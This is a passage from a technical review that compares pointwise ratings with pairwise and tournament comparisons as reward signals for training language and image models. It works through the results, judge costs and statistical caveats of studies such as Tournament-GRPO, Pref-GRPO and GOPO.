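| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted to pairs | 92.9 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. It scored within 0.3 points of the model trained on ratings, and the researchers conclude that the format matters little if training uses all the information in the labels. How training uses that information also matters, because a version that treated strength as a required margin between the two scores stayed at 91.5. The researchers picked the best of several saved models by RewardBench score, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

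The last two rows separate the effect of the pairwise loss from that of the pairwise labels. Converting ratings to pairs, much as VDR does, brought no improvement, while new comparisons by the same annotators added 0.7 points. Those comparisons contained information that the ratings lacked. Even when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. The choice of labels also affected the policy. DPO on the new comparisons raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on length-corrected AlpacaEval from 38.1 to 40.4, while DPO on converted ratings lowered it to 32.6.

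*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also found that recording the strength of preferences helps. Labellers took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer to express a preference as a willingness to pay than to say only which response was better. The model trained on the willingness-to-pay answers had 56 per cent less error in estimating reward differences, although this measure favours a model that has learned from the size of preferences.

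Ratings look much better than comparisons in a larger replication on the Nvidia data. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 language models with up to 10 billion parameters. Ratings gave the better RewardBench score for 37 of them, including Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 83.2 with ratings and 68.7 with comparisons.

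But the two sets of labels were not equally informative. The models trained on ratings learned from scores on several qualities, which Ahrabian and colleagues then weighted to match human preferences, while the comparisons recorded only which response was better. Many of the pairwise runs also seem to have failed outright. Falcon3 10B scored 85.9 with ratings but only 57.7 with comparisons, on a test where guessing gives 50, and Ahrabian and colleagues report more overfitting and instability in pairwise training. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model reached 91.5 from the same comparisons without using preference strength, so the low scores probably reflect the difficulty of training smaller models on about 7,000 pairs, not a lack of useful information in the comparisons.

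## Rubric scores against tournaments with the same judge and data

Studies of labels don't show what happens when one judge supplies both formats during policy training. *Tournament-GRPO*, from May 2026, comes close to testing this. Its main reinforcement learning runs all use the same starting policy, prompts, rubrics, judge model, number of rollouts and number of training steps. They differ in what the judge decides and how code turns its decisions into a reward.

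The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives a question, searches the web, opens pages and writes a report. Before training, GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each prompt and marked each as critical, important or nice to have. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the prompt, the criteria and one or more of the policy's eight rollouts, and gives a verdict without an explanation.

Like ArenaRL's developers, the researchers expected pointwise scores to be badly calibrated and to bunch together. They also expected that scores on the easy rubric criteria would stop varying once the policy had learned to satisfy them, and that the policy might neglect harder criteria, such as the use of evidence.

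### How verdicts become rewards

A single overall score is the reward that takes the least compute. The judge reads the whole rubric and rates the report from 0 to 10, and code divides the rating by 10. The alternative scores each criterion in a separate call and takes a weighted average, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three levels of importance. The researchers tried both kinds of score with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by its standard deviation.

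*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed another way to combine several scores. GRPO adds the scores and normalises the total within the group. GDPO normalises each score within the group first, then adds the results and rescales them across the whole batch. Suppose two groups each contain two rollouts, judged on two pass-or-fail criteria. One rollout in each group fails both criteria. The other passes one criterion in the first group and both in the second. GRPO produces advantages of ±0.71 in both groups (using the sample standard deviation; the population standard deviation would give ±1). Before the final rescaling, GDPO produces ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second. GDPO also prevents a criterion with closely bunched scores from having almost no effect on the total, but it magnifies any noise in those scores.

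For the all-pairs reward, the judge picks a winner in each of the 28 possible pairs, and each rollout's reward is its win rate.

Tournament-GRPO uses knockouts. In the binary version, code shuffles the eight rollouts and pairs them off. The judge picks a winner from each pair, the four winners meet in a second round, and two reach the final. Every win earns a point, so the champion gets 3. The whole tournament runs M times with fresh draws, and code adds up each rollout's points s_i and rescales the totals within the group:

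r_i = (s_i − min) / (max − min).

In the other version, the judge reads four rollouts at a time and picks two, and the tournament ends when two remain. GRPO normalises the rewards again afterwards, so the rescaling matters only because every run adds a reward for correct formatting. That reward can outweigh the differences between closely bunched scores more easily than the differences between win rates.

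A repeated knockout favours the best rollout much more strongly than the win rate does, so it is not just a way to estimate the win rate with less compute. The table assumes that the judge always picks the better rollout, and it averages the binary tournament over many draws.

| True rank in the group | Win rate over all pairs | Average tournament reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
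| 3 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After GRPO's normalisation, tournaments give the best rollout an advantage of about +2.3 and the second-best +0.6, while win rates give them about +1.5 and +1.1. Groups of four have a different bias, because the best two rollouts always survive to the end and a consistent judge would never separate them. Any difference in results between tournaments and all-pairs comparison could therefore come from the spacing of the rewards as well as the schedule of comparisons.

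An example in the paper illustrates that the judge is not perfectly consistent. Eight rollouts for a prompt about sanitation in South Africa went through two binary tournaments, and the highest total was 3 points. Each tournament's champion earns 3 points, so if the total covers both tournaments, as the method specifies, each champion must have lost in the first round of the other tournament. A judge with a fixed ranking would have given the best rollout all 6 points. After rescaling, the rollout with 3 points still received the full reward of 1.

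### Judge calls and training time

The number of judge calls depends as much on how the judge scores as on whether it compares responses. These are the figures for a group of eight responses.

| Reward | Judge calls | Reports read, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Single overall score | 8 | 8 |
| Per-criterion scores, 5 to 7 criteria | 40 to 56 | 40 to 56 |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 |
| Binary tournament, once | 7 | 14 |
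| Binary tournament, four times | 28 | 56 |
| Groups of four, once | 3 | 12 |
| Groups of four, eight times | 24 | 96 |

The cost table in *Tournament-GRPO* lists 8 calls for pointwise scoring next to an average result of 38.98. But that result is averaged over five methods, three of which score every criterion separately. The five methods should average 27 to 37 calls, about as many as comparing all pairs.

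*RankBuffer* counted calls and tokens over a whole training run, with three to five criteria per prompt.

| Reward | Judge calls | Judge tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Single overall score, GRPO | 31,374 | 25.0 |
| Per-criterion scores, GDPO | 144,236 | 86.9 |
| Binary tournament, three times | 84,000 | 157.3 |
| All pairs, win rate | 104,028 | 200.8 |

Scoring each criterion separately took 4.6 times as many calls as giving a single score, and more calls than comparing all pairs. But it used less than half as many tokens as comparing all pairs, because each call covers one response and one criterion.

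Training times in *Tournament-GRPO* differ far more than these counts suggest. The pointwise runs averaged 11.5 hours and the all-pairs run took 88.6. Binary tournaments took 59.7 hours with one repeat, 62.9 with two, 67.8 with three and 73.1 with four. Each extra tournament added seven calls per prompt but only three to five hours, so judging cannot explain why a single tournament took 48 hours longer than pointwise scoring. Longer rollouts or a different use of the hardware might explain it. All pairs also took 15 hours longer than four tournaments, even though both used the same number of calls and a tournament has to finish one round before it can start the next. The times are therefore a poor guide to how long each format would take another developer.

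### Results on DeepResearch Bench

The main test uses the 100 research tasks that Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DeepResearch Bench*. A judge marks each report alongside a reference report, using criteria written for the task. The score is the report's percentage of their combined marks, so 50 means the two received equal marks. Du and colleagues chose this design because a judge that scored reports one at a time gave nearly all of them high marks.

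Their references came from Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, and their judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Tournament-GRPO* instead uses Qwen2.5-72B, the same judge it used in training. Some of its 7-billion-parameter policies scored above 50, which would put them ahead of Google's research agent. It is more likely that the judge was lenient, so the gaps between policies are more informative than the scores themselves.

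The untrained policy scored 32.13. The next table shows the baselines after one pass through the training data (step 600) and after two (step 1,100).

| Reward and optimiser | Step 600 | Step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single overall score, Dr. GRPO | 35.95 | 37.38 |
| Single overall score, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Per-criterion scores, Dr. GRPO | 36.97 | 37.51 |
| Per-criterion scores, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
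| Per-criterion scores, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| All pairs, GRPO | 46.25 | 50.57 |

At step 600, the all-pairs method led every pointwise method by at least 3.5 points. By step 1,100, GDPO had gained ten points and caught up. GDPO received the same kind of per-criterion scores as the GRPO run that reached 41.20 and differed only in how it normalised them. If the gap between GDPO and GRPO is real, much of the weakness of pointwise rewards in this experiment came from how GRPO combined the scores, not from the judge seeing one report at a time.

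The run with a single overall score fell back to the level of the untrained policy. If that run had been the only pointwise baseline, comparing all pairs would have looked 18 points better than pointwise scoring. Per-criterion scores did better than single scores with both optimisers, whereas Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from a single rating.

The researchers tried ten tournament settings.

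| Setting | Step 600 | Step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, M = 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Binary, M = 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Binary, M = 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Binary, M = 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Binary, M = 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| Groups of four, M = 1 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| Groups of four, M = 2 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| Groups of four, M = 3 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| Groups of four, M = 4 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| Groups of four, M = 8 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

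The lead over the strongest baseline, the pointwise method GDPO, is 4.38 points. The abstract gives it as 4.52, which is the gap between 55.09 and the 50.57 scored by the all-pairs baseline.

Binary tournaments with M = 4 offer a fairer comparison with all pairs, because both use 28 calls. Their scores were nearly equal at step 600 (46.33 against 46.25), but the tournament was 4.5 points ahead at step 1,100. Order effects may have contributed to this gap, because the tournament method shuffles the rollouts before each round, while the paper describes no shuffling for all pairs, where the judge sees each pair in only one order.

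### Ten settings with one run each

Each tournament run used 1,696 to 3,648 GPU-hours, and each figure in the two tables comes from a single run. The researchers also chose the best setting by its score on the test itself, which favours tournaments because the tournament method had ten attempts and the all-pairs method had one.

The ten tournament settings averaged 47.1 at step 600 and 51.8 at step 1,100, with standard deviations of 3.9 and 3.1. Both averages were only about one point above all pairs. If the settings were equally good and differed only by chance, the best would be expected to score about 53 and 57. The best scores were actually 52.28 and 55.09, so chance alone could explain how far they were above the average.

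The correlation between the step 600 and step 1,100 columns is −0.01. If some settings were truly better than others, those ahead at step 600 should usually have been ahead at step 1,100 too. Groups of four with M = 8 rose 14 points, from last place to first. Binary tournaments with M = 3 fell from first place to ninth, and a developer who had chosen that setting at step 600 would have ended up below both GDPO and all pairs.

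The researchers attribute these reversals to the stage of training. They argue that a binary knockout is useful early on, when rollouts differ a lot, because it picks out the strong ones. Later, when most rollouts are good, they expect groups of four to work better because more than one rollout can win. Their results only partly fit this explanation. With M = 4, groups of four were ahead at step 600 and binary tournaments at step 1,100, the opposite of the order they expected.

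How much scores vary from run to run depends on the task. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs on mathematics that differed only in random seed averaged 50.22, 50.16 and 49.50. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two of three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model scored about 76, and the third scored 68.7. Most gaps in *Tournament-GRPO* are too large to be explained by variation of the first size, but variation of the second size could explain the entire gap between all pairs and the best tournament.

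The advantage over ordinary GRPO has more support. The researchers repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter policy, and again with the original policy and Qwen3-30B as the judge. Both times, they used groups of four and varied M from 1 to 4.

| GRPO reward, step 1,100 | 3B policy | Qwen3-30B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Single overall score | 39.16 | 38.95 |
| Per-criterion scores | 41.67 | 47.65 |
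| Tournaments, lowest to highest | 45.88 to 48.94 | 49.28 to 55.75 |

Across the main experiment and both checkpoints, tournaments beat the better of the two GRPO baselines in 33 of 36 comparisons. Several tournament runs share each baseline, so the comparisons are not independent, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance. Neither repetition included GDPO or all pairs, the two baselines that came closest to the tournaments.

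### A different judge and a medical test

The researchers had Qwen3-30B evaluate the step-600 policies to check that the policies had not just learned the preferences of their training judge, Qwen2.5-72B. They also tested policies on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of clinical tasks. The tournament ranges in the table cover M from 1 to 4, with groups of four in the first two columns and binary tournaments in the third.

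| Reward and optimiser | Training judge | Unseen judge | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 32.13 | 14.12 | 47.26 |
| Single overall score, Dr. GRPO | 35.95 | 28.13 | 49.98 |
| Single overall score, GRPO | 38.60 | 30.45 | 50.39 |
| Per-criterion scores, Dr. GRPO | 36.97 | 30.02 | 49.31 |
| Per-criterion scores, GRPO | 42.79 | 24.22 | 50.55 |
| Per-criterion scores, GDPO | 40.61 | 33.53 | 48.21 |
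| All pairs | 46.25 | 35.50 | 51.69 |
| Tournaments | 42.60 to 49.99 | 38.64 to 43.06 | 51.05 to 52.54 |

All four tournament policies beat all pairs by 3.1 to 7.6 points under the unseen judge. This result is better evidence for tournaments than the original scores because it does not depend on picking the best setting. It also makes it unlikely that the tournament policies only learned to score well with the training judge.

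Among the pointwise methods, GRPO with per-criterion scores dropped from first to last, while the other four kept their order. GDPO became the best pointwise method, two points behind all pairs. The GRPO policy may have learned habits that only its training judge rewards. But the other two runs with per-criterion scores held up much better, so per-criterion scores do not always have this effect.

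The researchers repeated the unseen judge's evaluation three times and found standard deviations of at most 0.1 points, from which they conclude that the improvements are stable. The repetitions show that the judge gives the same policy nearly the same score each time, but they don't measure how much the score would change if the researchers trained the policy again, which is the larger uncertainty. The untrained policy also scored 14.12 in this evaluation but 23.59 in the separate experiment with Qwen3-30B as judge, an unexplained difference of more than nine points.

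On HealthBench Professional, the gaps nearly disappeared. Comparing all pairs scored 51.69, and the best pointwise method, GRPO with per-criterion scores, reached 50.55. Only one of the four tournament settings beat all pairs, by 0.85 points. GDPO, the best pointwise method under the unseen judge, was the worst here.

The absolute scores are again hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives OpenAI's own results on this test as 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for answers written by physicians. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model would be unlikely to reach 47.26 under the same grading. The test is still useful for comparing the policies with one another, and the results suggest that a large lead in research reports may bring little benefit on other tasks.

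### Retests with other policies

Two later papers included Tournament-GRPO as a baseline. *MatrixReward* shares several authors with Tournament-GRPO, and the code for *RankBuffer* comes from the same online account as Tournament-GRPO's, so a careless reimplementation is unlikely. Both papers trained policies on general prompts, without web research, and averaged results over four benchmarks of writing and general instructions.

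| Reward and optimiser | *RankBuffer*, Qwen3-8B | *MatrixReward*, Qwen3-8B | *MatrixReward*, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single overall score, GRPO | 53.06 | 54.77 | 38.28 |
| Per-criterion scores, GDPO | 48.63 | 55.62 | 38.31 |
| All pairs, win rate | 57.71 | 61.79 | 48.04 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 56.82 | 57.82 | 46.58 |

Both kinds of comparison beat both pointwise rewards in all three columns. DAPO, the strongest GRPO variant using single scores, was still 4 to 8 points behind all-pairs comparison, so changing the optimiser did not close the gap. As in the original experiment, the training judge also graded the tests.

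Tournaments finished behind all pairs every time, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Without a choice among ten settings, the lead they had on research reports did not carry over to the new tasks. *RankBuffer* also randomised presentation order for every comparison method, which would have removed any disadvantage that order effects had caused for all pairs. The tasks themselves could also be responsible, since short answers may be easier to compare consistently than long reports.

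GDPO did not keep its advantage over ordinary GRPO either. It was 4.4 points behind in *RankBuffer*. In *MatrixReward* it was less than a point ahead on Qwen3-8B, and the two methods were level on Qwen2.5-7B. But *MatrixReward* improves per-criterion scores in another way. It gives more weight to criteria that separate the current rollouts and less to criteria that duplicate one another, then rewards each rollout according to how close its set of scores is to the best and worst in the group. With Qwen3-8B this pointwise method reached 57.86, level with the tournament and about four points below comparing all pairs.

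## How much of the gain comes from the format and how much from the judge

Most studies, including the one on Pairwise-RL, change the judge model along with the reward format. *Tournament-GRPO* used one judge model throughout, but its experiments still changed both how the judge read the reports and how code spaced the rewards.

A cleaner test keeps the pointwise judge's scores and converts them to win rates in code, so only the spacing of the rewards changes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on image generation in *Pref-GRPO*.

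### Converting one judge's scores

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with GRPO on about 5,000 prompts, sampling eight images for each. One run used raw scores from UnifiedReward, a model that rates a single image, and another used the same scores converted to win rates. The full method, Pref-GRPO, took its win rates from a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, which picks the better of two images.

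The main test, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each image for one to five things the prompt asked for, and the overall score averages the pass rates for ten skills. GenEval, an older test, checks objects, counts, colours and positions. The last three columns show scores from models that rate an image's quality or appeal and were not used in training.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
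|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward, raw scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO, native pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

On UniGenBench, Pref-GRPO scores 5.84 points higher than training on raw pointwise scores. Converting those scores to the pairwise format accounts for 0.70 points of the lead, or 12 per cent, and changing the judge accounts for the other 5.14. On GenEval, the lead is 3.25 points, of which conversion accounts for 0.85, or 26 per cent. On the three quality measures, conversion accounts for between 17 and 21 per cent of the lead.

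Even the 12 per cent is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues report only one result for each reward and don't report how much results vary between training runs. They also give two UniGenBench scores for the same untrained FLUX.1-dev, 61.30 in one table and 60.97 in another. That difference of 0.33 is almost half the gain from conversion.

The other 88 per cent doesn't measure judge quality alone either, because UnifiedReward-Think is a different model from UnifiedReward and also takes two images at once. A run in which UnifiedReward-Think scored images one at a time would have separated the effects of the model and the format, but the comparison doesn't include one.

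The breakdown by skill suggests that what the judge detects matters a lot. Compared with training on raw scores, Pref-GRPO raised the pass rate for rendering text from 34.4 to 47.1 per cent and for logical reasoning from 32.1 to 44.1, while grammar rose by less than a point. If a judge misses spelling errors, changing the spacing of its scores will not teach the generator to spell. Wang and colleagues do not break down the converted run by skill, though, so conversion may have helped with text as well.

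### Stability and benchmark scores

Wang and colleagues interpret the same experiment differently. They call relative comparison the "key stabilizing factor" and treat the better judge as a further improvement. Like ArenaRL's developers, they blame GRPO's normalisation for magnifying trivial differences between scores that are close together.

The main evidence is the images' appearance. Under raw UnifiedReward scores, the images gradually became unnaturally dark while the reward kept rising. Under HPSv2, another pointwise model, they became oversaturated, and quality began to collapse around step 160. Converting the UnifiedReward scores to win rates, without changing the judge, visibly reduced the darkening.

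This is compatible with a 12 per cent share of the benchmark gain, because UniGenBench mostly tests whether a picture contains the right things, so a dark picture of a panda on the Great Wall can still pass. A developer could therefore get most of the available stability from conversion and most of the available accuracy from a better judge.

The evidence on stability is thinner than the evidence on benchmarks. It consists of sample images, with no count of how many darkened and no blind human ratings. The policy trained on raw scores beats the starting model on every quality measure, so those measures show no damage from the drift. UnifiedReward rated this policy 3.14 and the policy trained on the converted scores 3.20, which is puzzling because the raw-score policy should have rated higher if it had been exploiting UnifiedReward more heavily. Wang and colleagues also did not convert the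 HPSv2 scores, although training went wrong fastest under that judge.

Wang and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking when they supplemented the pairwise comparisons in Pref-GRPO with a raw score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The UniGenBench score rose to 70.02 and the GenEval score to 71.26, while image quality fell slightly.

### Label noise and judging time

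Wang and colleagues tested Pref-GRPO with an unreliable judge by reversing each pairwise verdict with a probability of 10 per cent. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92 and GenEval from 70.53 to 70.12, but both were still above the results for raw scores.

Random reversals are a mild error for this reward. An image with a true win rate of w has an average measured win rate of 0.1 + 0.8w, which leaves the average order unchanged, and GRPO's normalisation undoes the shrinkage. With seven comparisons per image, the remaining scatter is about as large as the gap between neighbouring ranks. A judge that always prefers darker images makes errors that do not average out. Wang and colleagues did not add noise to the pointwise scores, so the test does not show which format tolerates noise better.

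The noise test gives a rough idea of how much the judge's accuracy matters. If the judge originally agreed with people on 75 per cent of pairs, the reversals would have lowered that to 70 per cent, and they reduced the UniGenBench score by 1.54 points. That drop is more than twice the gain from conversion but much smaller than the 5.14-point gap between the two judges, so the judges probably differ in which errors they make as well as how many.

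Pairwise comparisons added little time to training. In a timing test with eight images per prompt, computing the rewards for one step took 3 seconds with pointwise scores and 7 seconds with pairwise verdicts, although the number of requests to the judge rose from 32 to 112. With sixteen images per prompt, pointwise scores took 5 seconds and 64 requests, while pairwise verdicts took 22 seconds and 480 requests. Four dedicated GPUs served the judge and handled many requests in parallel, so a developer with less hardware would wait longer.

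### One judge asked in different ways

In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the complementary experiment, using the same judge model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to either rate images one at a time or compare them in pairs. In the pointwise run, they converted the ratings to ranks within each group before training. This made the pointwise rewards about as evenly spaced as win rates, so any advantage for pairs had to come from the judge seeing two images together.

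Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained with GRPO on groups of eight images, and each run was repeated with 16 random seeds. The win rate below is the share of prompts for which HPSv2.1 scored the trained model's image higher than the starting model's. HPSv2.1 was not used in these rewards.

| How the judge saw the eight images | Judge calls | Win rate (%) | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, rated from 1 to 10 | 8 | 56.2 | 68.0 |
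| All together, picking the best | 1 | 55.0 | 68.1 |
| In pairs, one order | 28 | 62.6 | 68.3 |
| In pairs, both orders, counting votes | 56 | 63.2 | 68.6 |
| In pairs, both orders, adding up the judge's confidence | 56 | 66.4 | 69.1 |

Showing the judge pairs raised the win rate by 6.4 points over single ratings, and the best way of using pairs, which Chang and colleagues call Swap-Pair, raised it by 10.2 points (95 per cent interval 6.2 to 14.2). Calling the judge more times would not have helped the pointwise run, because its ratings are averages over the judge's probabilities and come out the same each time. Some of Pref-GRPO's gain from its native judge could therefore have come from showing the judge two images at once, even if the underlying model was no better.

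The run in which the judge saw all eight images did no better than single ratings, so seeing more than one image was not enough to produce the gain. Order effects are part of the reason. In the run that judged each pair in only one order, the judge chose the first image 62.5 per cent of the time. The code always put the earlier sample first, so the first image in each group had an average reward of 0.625 and the last 0.376, regardless of how they looked. Pref-GRPO's released code also queries the judge only once per pair.

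The gains were much smaller on GenEval, where the untrained model scored 67.0 and every run scored between 68.0 and 69.1. Chang and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, in which people preferred Swap-Pair's images to the one-order run's in 54.6 per cent of judgements. The evaluation did not include the pointwise run.

The same paper reports a rerun of Pref-GRPO with its original judge. Over eight seeds, the win rate was 58.5 per cent for Pref-GRPO and 57.4 per cent for raw UnifiedReward scores, with standard deviations between seeds of more than 5 points. On GenEval, raw scores did slightly better, at 68.7 against 68.5. The rerun used a different generator, small batches and only 200 steps, so it doesn't refute the original result. But it suggests that the 5.84-point lead depends on the set-up.

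The one-order run with Qwen3-VL-8B closely follows Pref-GRPO's scheme and reached 62.6, compared with 58.5 for Pref-GRPO's own judge. Changing the judge within a single format therefore changed the result by about 4 points, less than the 10-point gap between the best and pointwise uses of Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Two judges on the same backbone

*ReinDriveGen* keeps less fixed between its pointwise and pairwise judges. They share a frozen image encoder, but each has its own small network on top, so the network changes along with the reward format. The pairwise network receives the features of two vehicle images together, in both orders, while the pointwise network receives the features of one image. The pairwise judge was 95 per cent accurate and the pointwise judge 91 per cent, so the pairwise judge made just over half as many errors.

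The training labels came from an automatic ranking instead of from people. The researchers generated each driving video three times, guiding the generator with a rendering of the scene at every frame, every second frame or every fourth frame. They ranked videos with more frequent guidance higher, because sparser guidance produces worse-looking vehicles. A judge that is highly accurate on such pairs may still miss subtler faults.

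The researchers then trained the video generator with each judge for 200 steps on five unusual scenarios, including a car spinning on the spot and one rolling over. They report that pointwise rewards brought limited improvement and sometimes visible artefacts, while pairwise rewards gave vehicles better shape, texture and lighting. They support this with example frames but no scores. For their main model, they tracked how often the judge preferred the trained generator's vehicles to the original's, but they don't report this for the pointwise run.

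The way verdicts were converted to rewards could also have affected the outcome. The pairwise run discarded doubtful verdicts by counting an image as a winner only if the judge was at least 85 per cent confident, while the pointwise run had no comparable filter. Applying a similar threshold to differences between pointwise scores would have shown how much of the visible improvement came from the filter and how much from the four-point difference in accuracy.

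### The conversion test on language models

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, ran a close equivalent of Pref-GRPO's conversion test on text. They trained Qwen3 models to summarise posts and to chat, using an ordinary pointwise reward model. One run used GRPO on the raw scores. The other kept only each response's rank in its group of G and set the advantage to

A = 2 − 4(rank − 1) / (G − 1),

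so the best response gets +2 and the worst −2. If w is the win rate that code would compute from the same scores, this is simply 4w − 2.

GPT-5 compared the two policies' outputs at matching points in training. The table shows how often it preferred the policy trained on ranks, averaged over three sampling temperatures.

| Policy size | Summaries, all checkpoints (%) | Summaries, last checkpoint (%) | Chat, all checkpoints (%) | Chat, last checkpoint (%) |
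|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 55 | 56 | 51 | 52 |
| 4 billion | 53 | 51 | 53 | 54 |
| 8 billion | 57 | 56 | 53 | 57 |

The rank-based policies did better than the GRPO policies in every comparison, but only modestly. The larger effect was on training speed. The rank-based policies reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and at that point GPT-5 chose them over the finished GRPO policies 50 to 53 per cent of the time.

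The faster learning may come more from the size of the advantages than from their even spacing. With groups of eight, the rank advantages are typically 31 per cent larger than GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues link this to larger updates and faster drift from the reference model. If they had divided the ranks by their standard deviation, as GRPO does with any reward, the advantages would have ranged from +1.53 to −1.53 and the two runs would have differed only in spacing. Larger updates would also explain why the 4-billion-parameter model's lead in summarisation faded, from 56 per cent over the first four checkpoints to 50 per cent over the last three. The 8-billion-parameter model's lead did not fade, so faster learning is probably not the whole explanation.

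In a second test, on mathematics, *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with scores from a process reward model, which rates the steps of a solution. The trained model averaged 36.4 per cent on seven benchmarks when GRPO used the raw scores, and 37.1 per cent when the scores were converted to ranks with Choi and colleagues' formula. Ranks did better on six of the seven benchmarks but 4 points worse on MATH500, and each figure comes from a single training run.

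When the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, conversion lowered the average from 37.4 to 36.0, with losses on all seven benchmarks. Conversion seems to need scores with a meaningful order, since ranking equally correct answers creates false differences between them.

Respacing a pointwise judge's scores brings a small gain on text benchmarks, roughly as it does for images, and part of that gain may come from larger updates. The evidence on stability is less settled. Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs converted scores into probabilities of beating a reference, which left one policy clearly better at the end of training and the other slightly worse.

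Asking the judge to compare responses also helps with text, as it did with images for Chang and colleagues. Switching the OpenRS judge from single responses to pairs added 1.9 points to the policy's average, nearly three times what conversion added in the mathematics experiment, though on different benchmarks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise reports that pairwise verdicts worked better than pointwise scores for training a language model with GRPO. Its developers compared each response with an anchor and kept the order of the two fixed for each prompt. Any preference for one position then affected the whole group alike, so they did not have to judge every pair twice.

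## Reward variance, ties and noise

Converting one judge's scores to win rates brought small gains in most of the tests that isolated this change. Wang and colleagues, who developed Pref-GRPO, attribute such gains to a wider spread of rewards. They argue that win rates move good images towards 1 and poor ones towards 0, which gives the optimiser a clearer signal than closely bunched scores. But a wider spread cannot help by itself under GRPO, because the algorithm divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

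### What the division cancels

If a judge scores out of 100 instead of 1, the gaps between scores and the standard deviation of the scores both become 100 times larger, so the advantages stay the same. In any group whose rewards are not all equal, the squares of the advantages average exactly 1.

Wang and colleagues write each advantage as Δr/σ, where Δr is the difference between a reward and the group mean and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They conclude that the size of the update is proportional to 1/σ, so bunched scores cause excessive updates. That would be true if Δr stayed the same while σ shrank, but σ is calculated from the values of Δr, so bunching shrinks both. Pref-GRPO also divides win rates by their own standard deviation, which cancels the larger variance that Wang and colleagues list as the method's first benefit.

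A narrower version of the argument holds up in ArenaRL's account of discriminative collapse, but it concerns the ratio of real differences to noise, which can't be determined from the spread alone. Wang and colleagues link the faster deterioration under HPSv2 to its scores being more tightly bunched than UnifiedReward's. They did not measure either judge's noise, so the bunching does not explain the faster deterioration.

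### Groups of two

With two responses, the formats are equivalent whenever they agree on the order. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the advantage of response i over response j is then

A_i = sign(r_i − r_j),

which is +1 for the higher reward, −1 for the lower and 0 for a tie. Apart from the KL penalty, the policy is being trained to maximise its probability of beating a response from its previous version, even though the judge never compared anything.

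As the group grows, pointwise GRPO moves away from maximising the probability of winning a comparison. Vojnovic and Yun find that, in the limit of very large groups, it maximises the average score divided by the standard deviation of scores under the previous policy. Rewards based on win rates still favour responses that are more likely to win, so the choice between pointwise and pairwise rewards matters more in groups of 8 or 16 than in groups of 2.

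Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *It Takes Two* that GRPO with two rollouts per prompt kept 98.1 per cent of the performance of GRPO with sixteen, using an eighth of the rollouts and 21 per cent of the training time. They argue that a larger group mainly makes the estimated update less noisy. For rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong, this fits Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, because on any one prompt the average reward and the probability of winning both rise with the share of right answers. With graded scores, however, keeping only the sign of the gap between two rewards discards its size. To show that the size doesn't matter, the experiment would have to be repeated with a judge's graded scores.

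### Even spacing

In larger groups, converting scores to win rates changes both the scale of the rewards and the spacing between them. In the group of four from the first section, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.052 and the win rates have one of 0.373, about seven times as large. GRPO removes this difference in scale by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but the difference in spacing remains.

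| Response | Score | Win rate | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | +1.72 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.84 | 2/3 | −0.38 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.83 | 1/3 | −0.57 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.82 | 0 | −0.76 | −1.34 |

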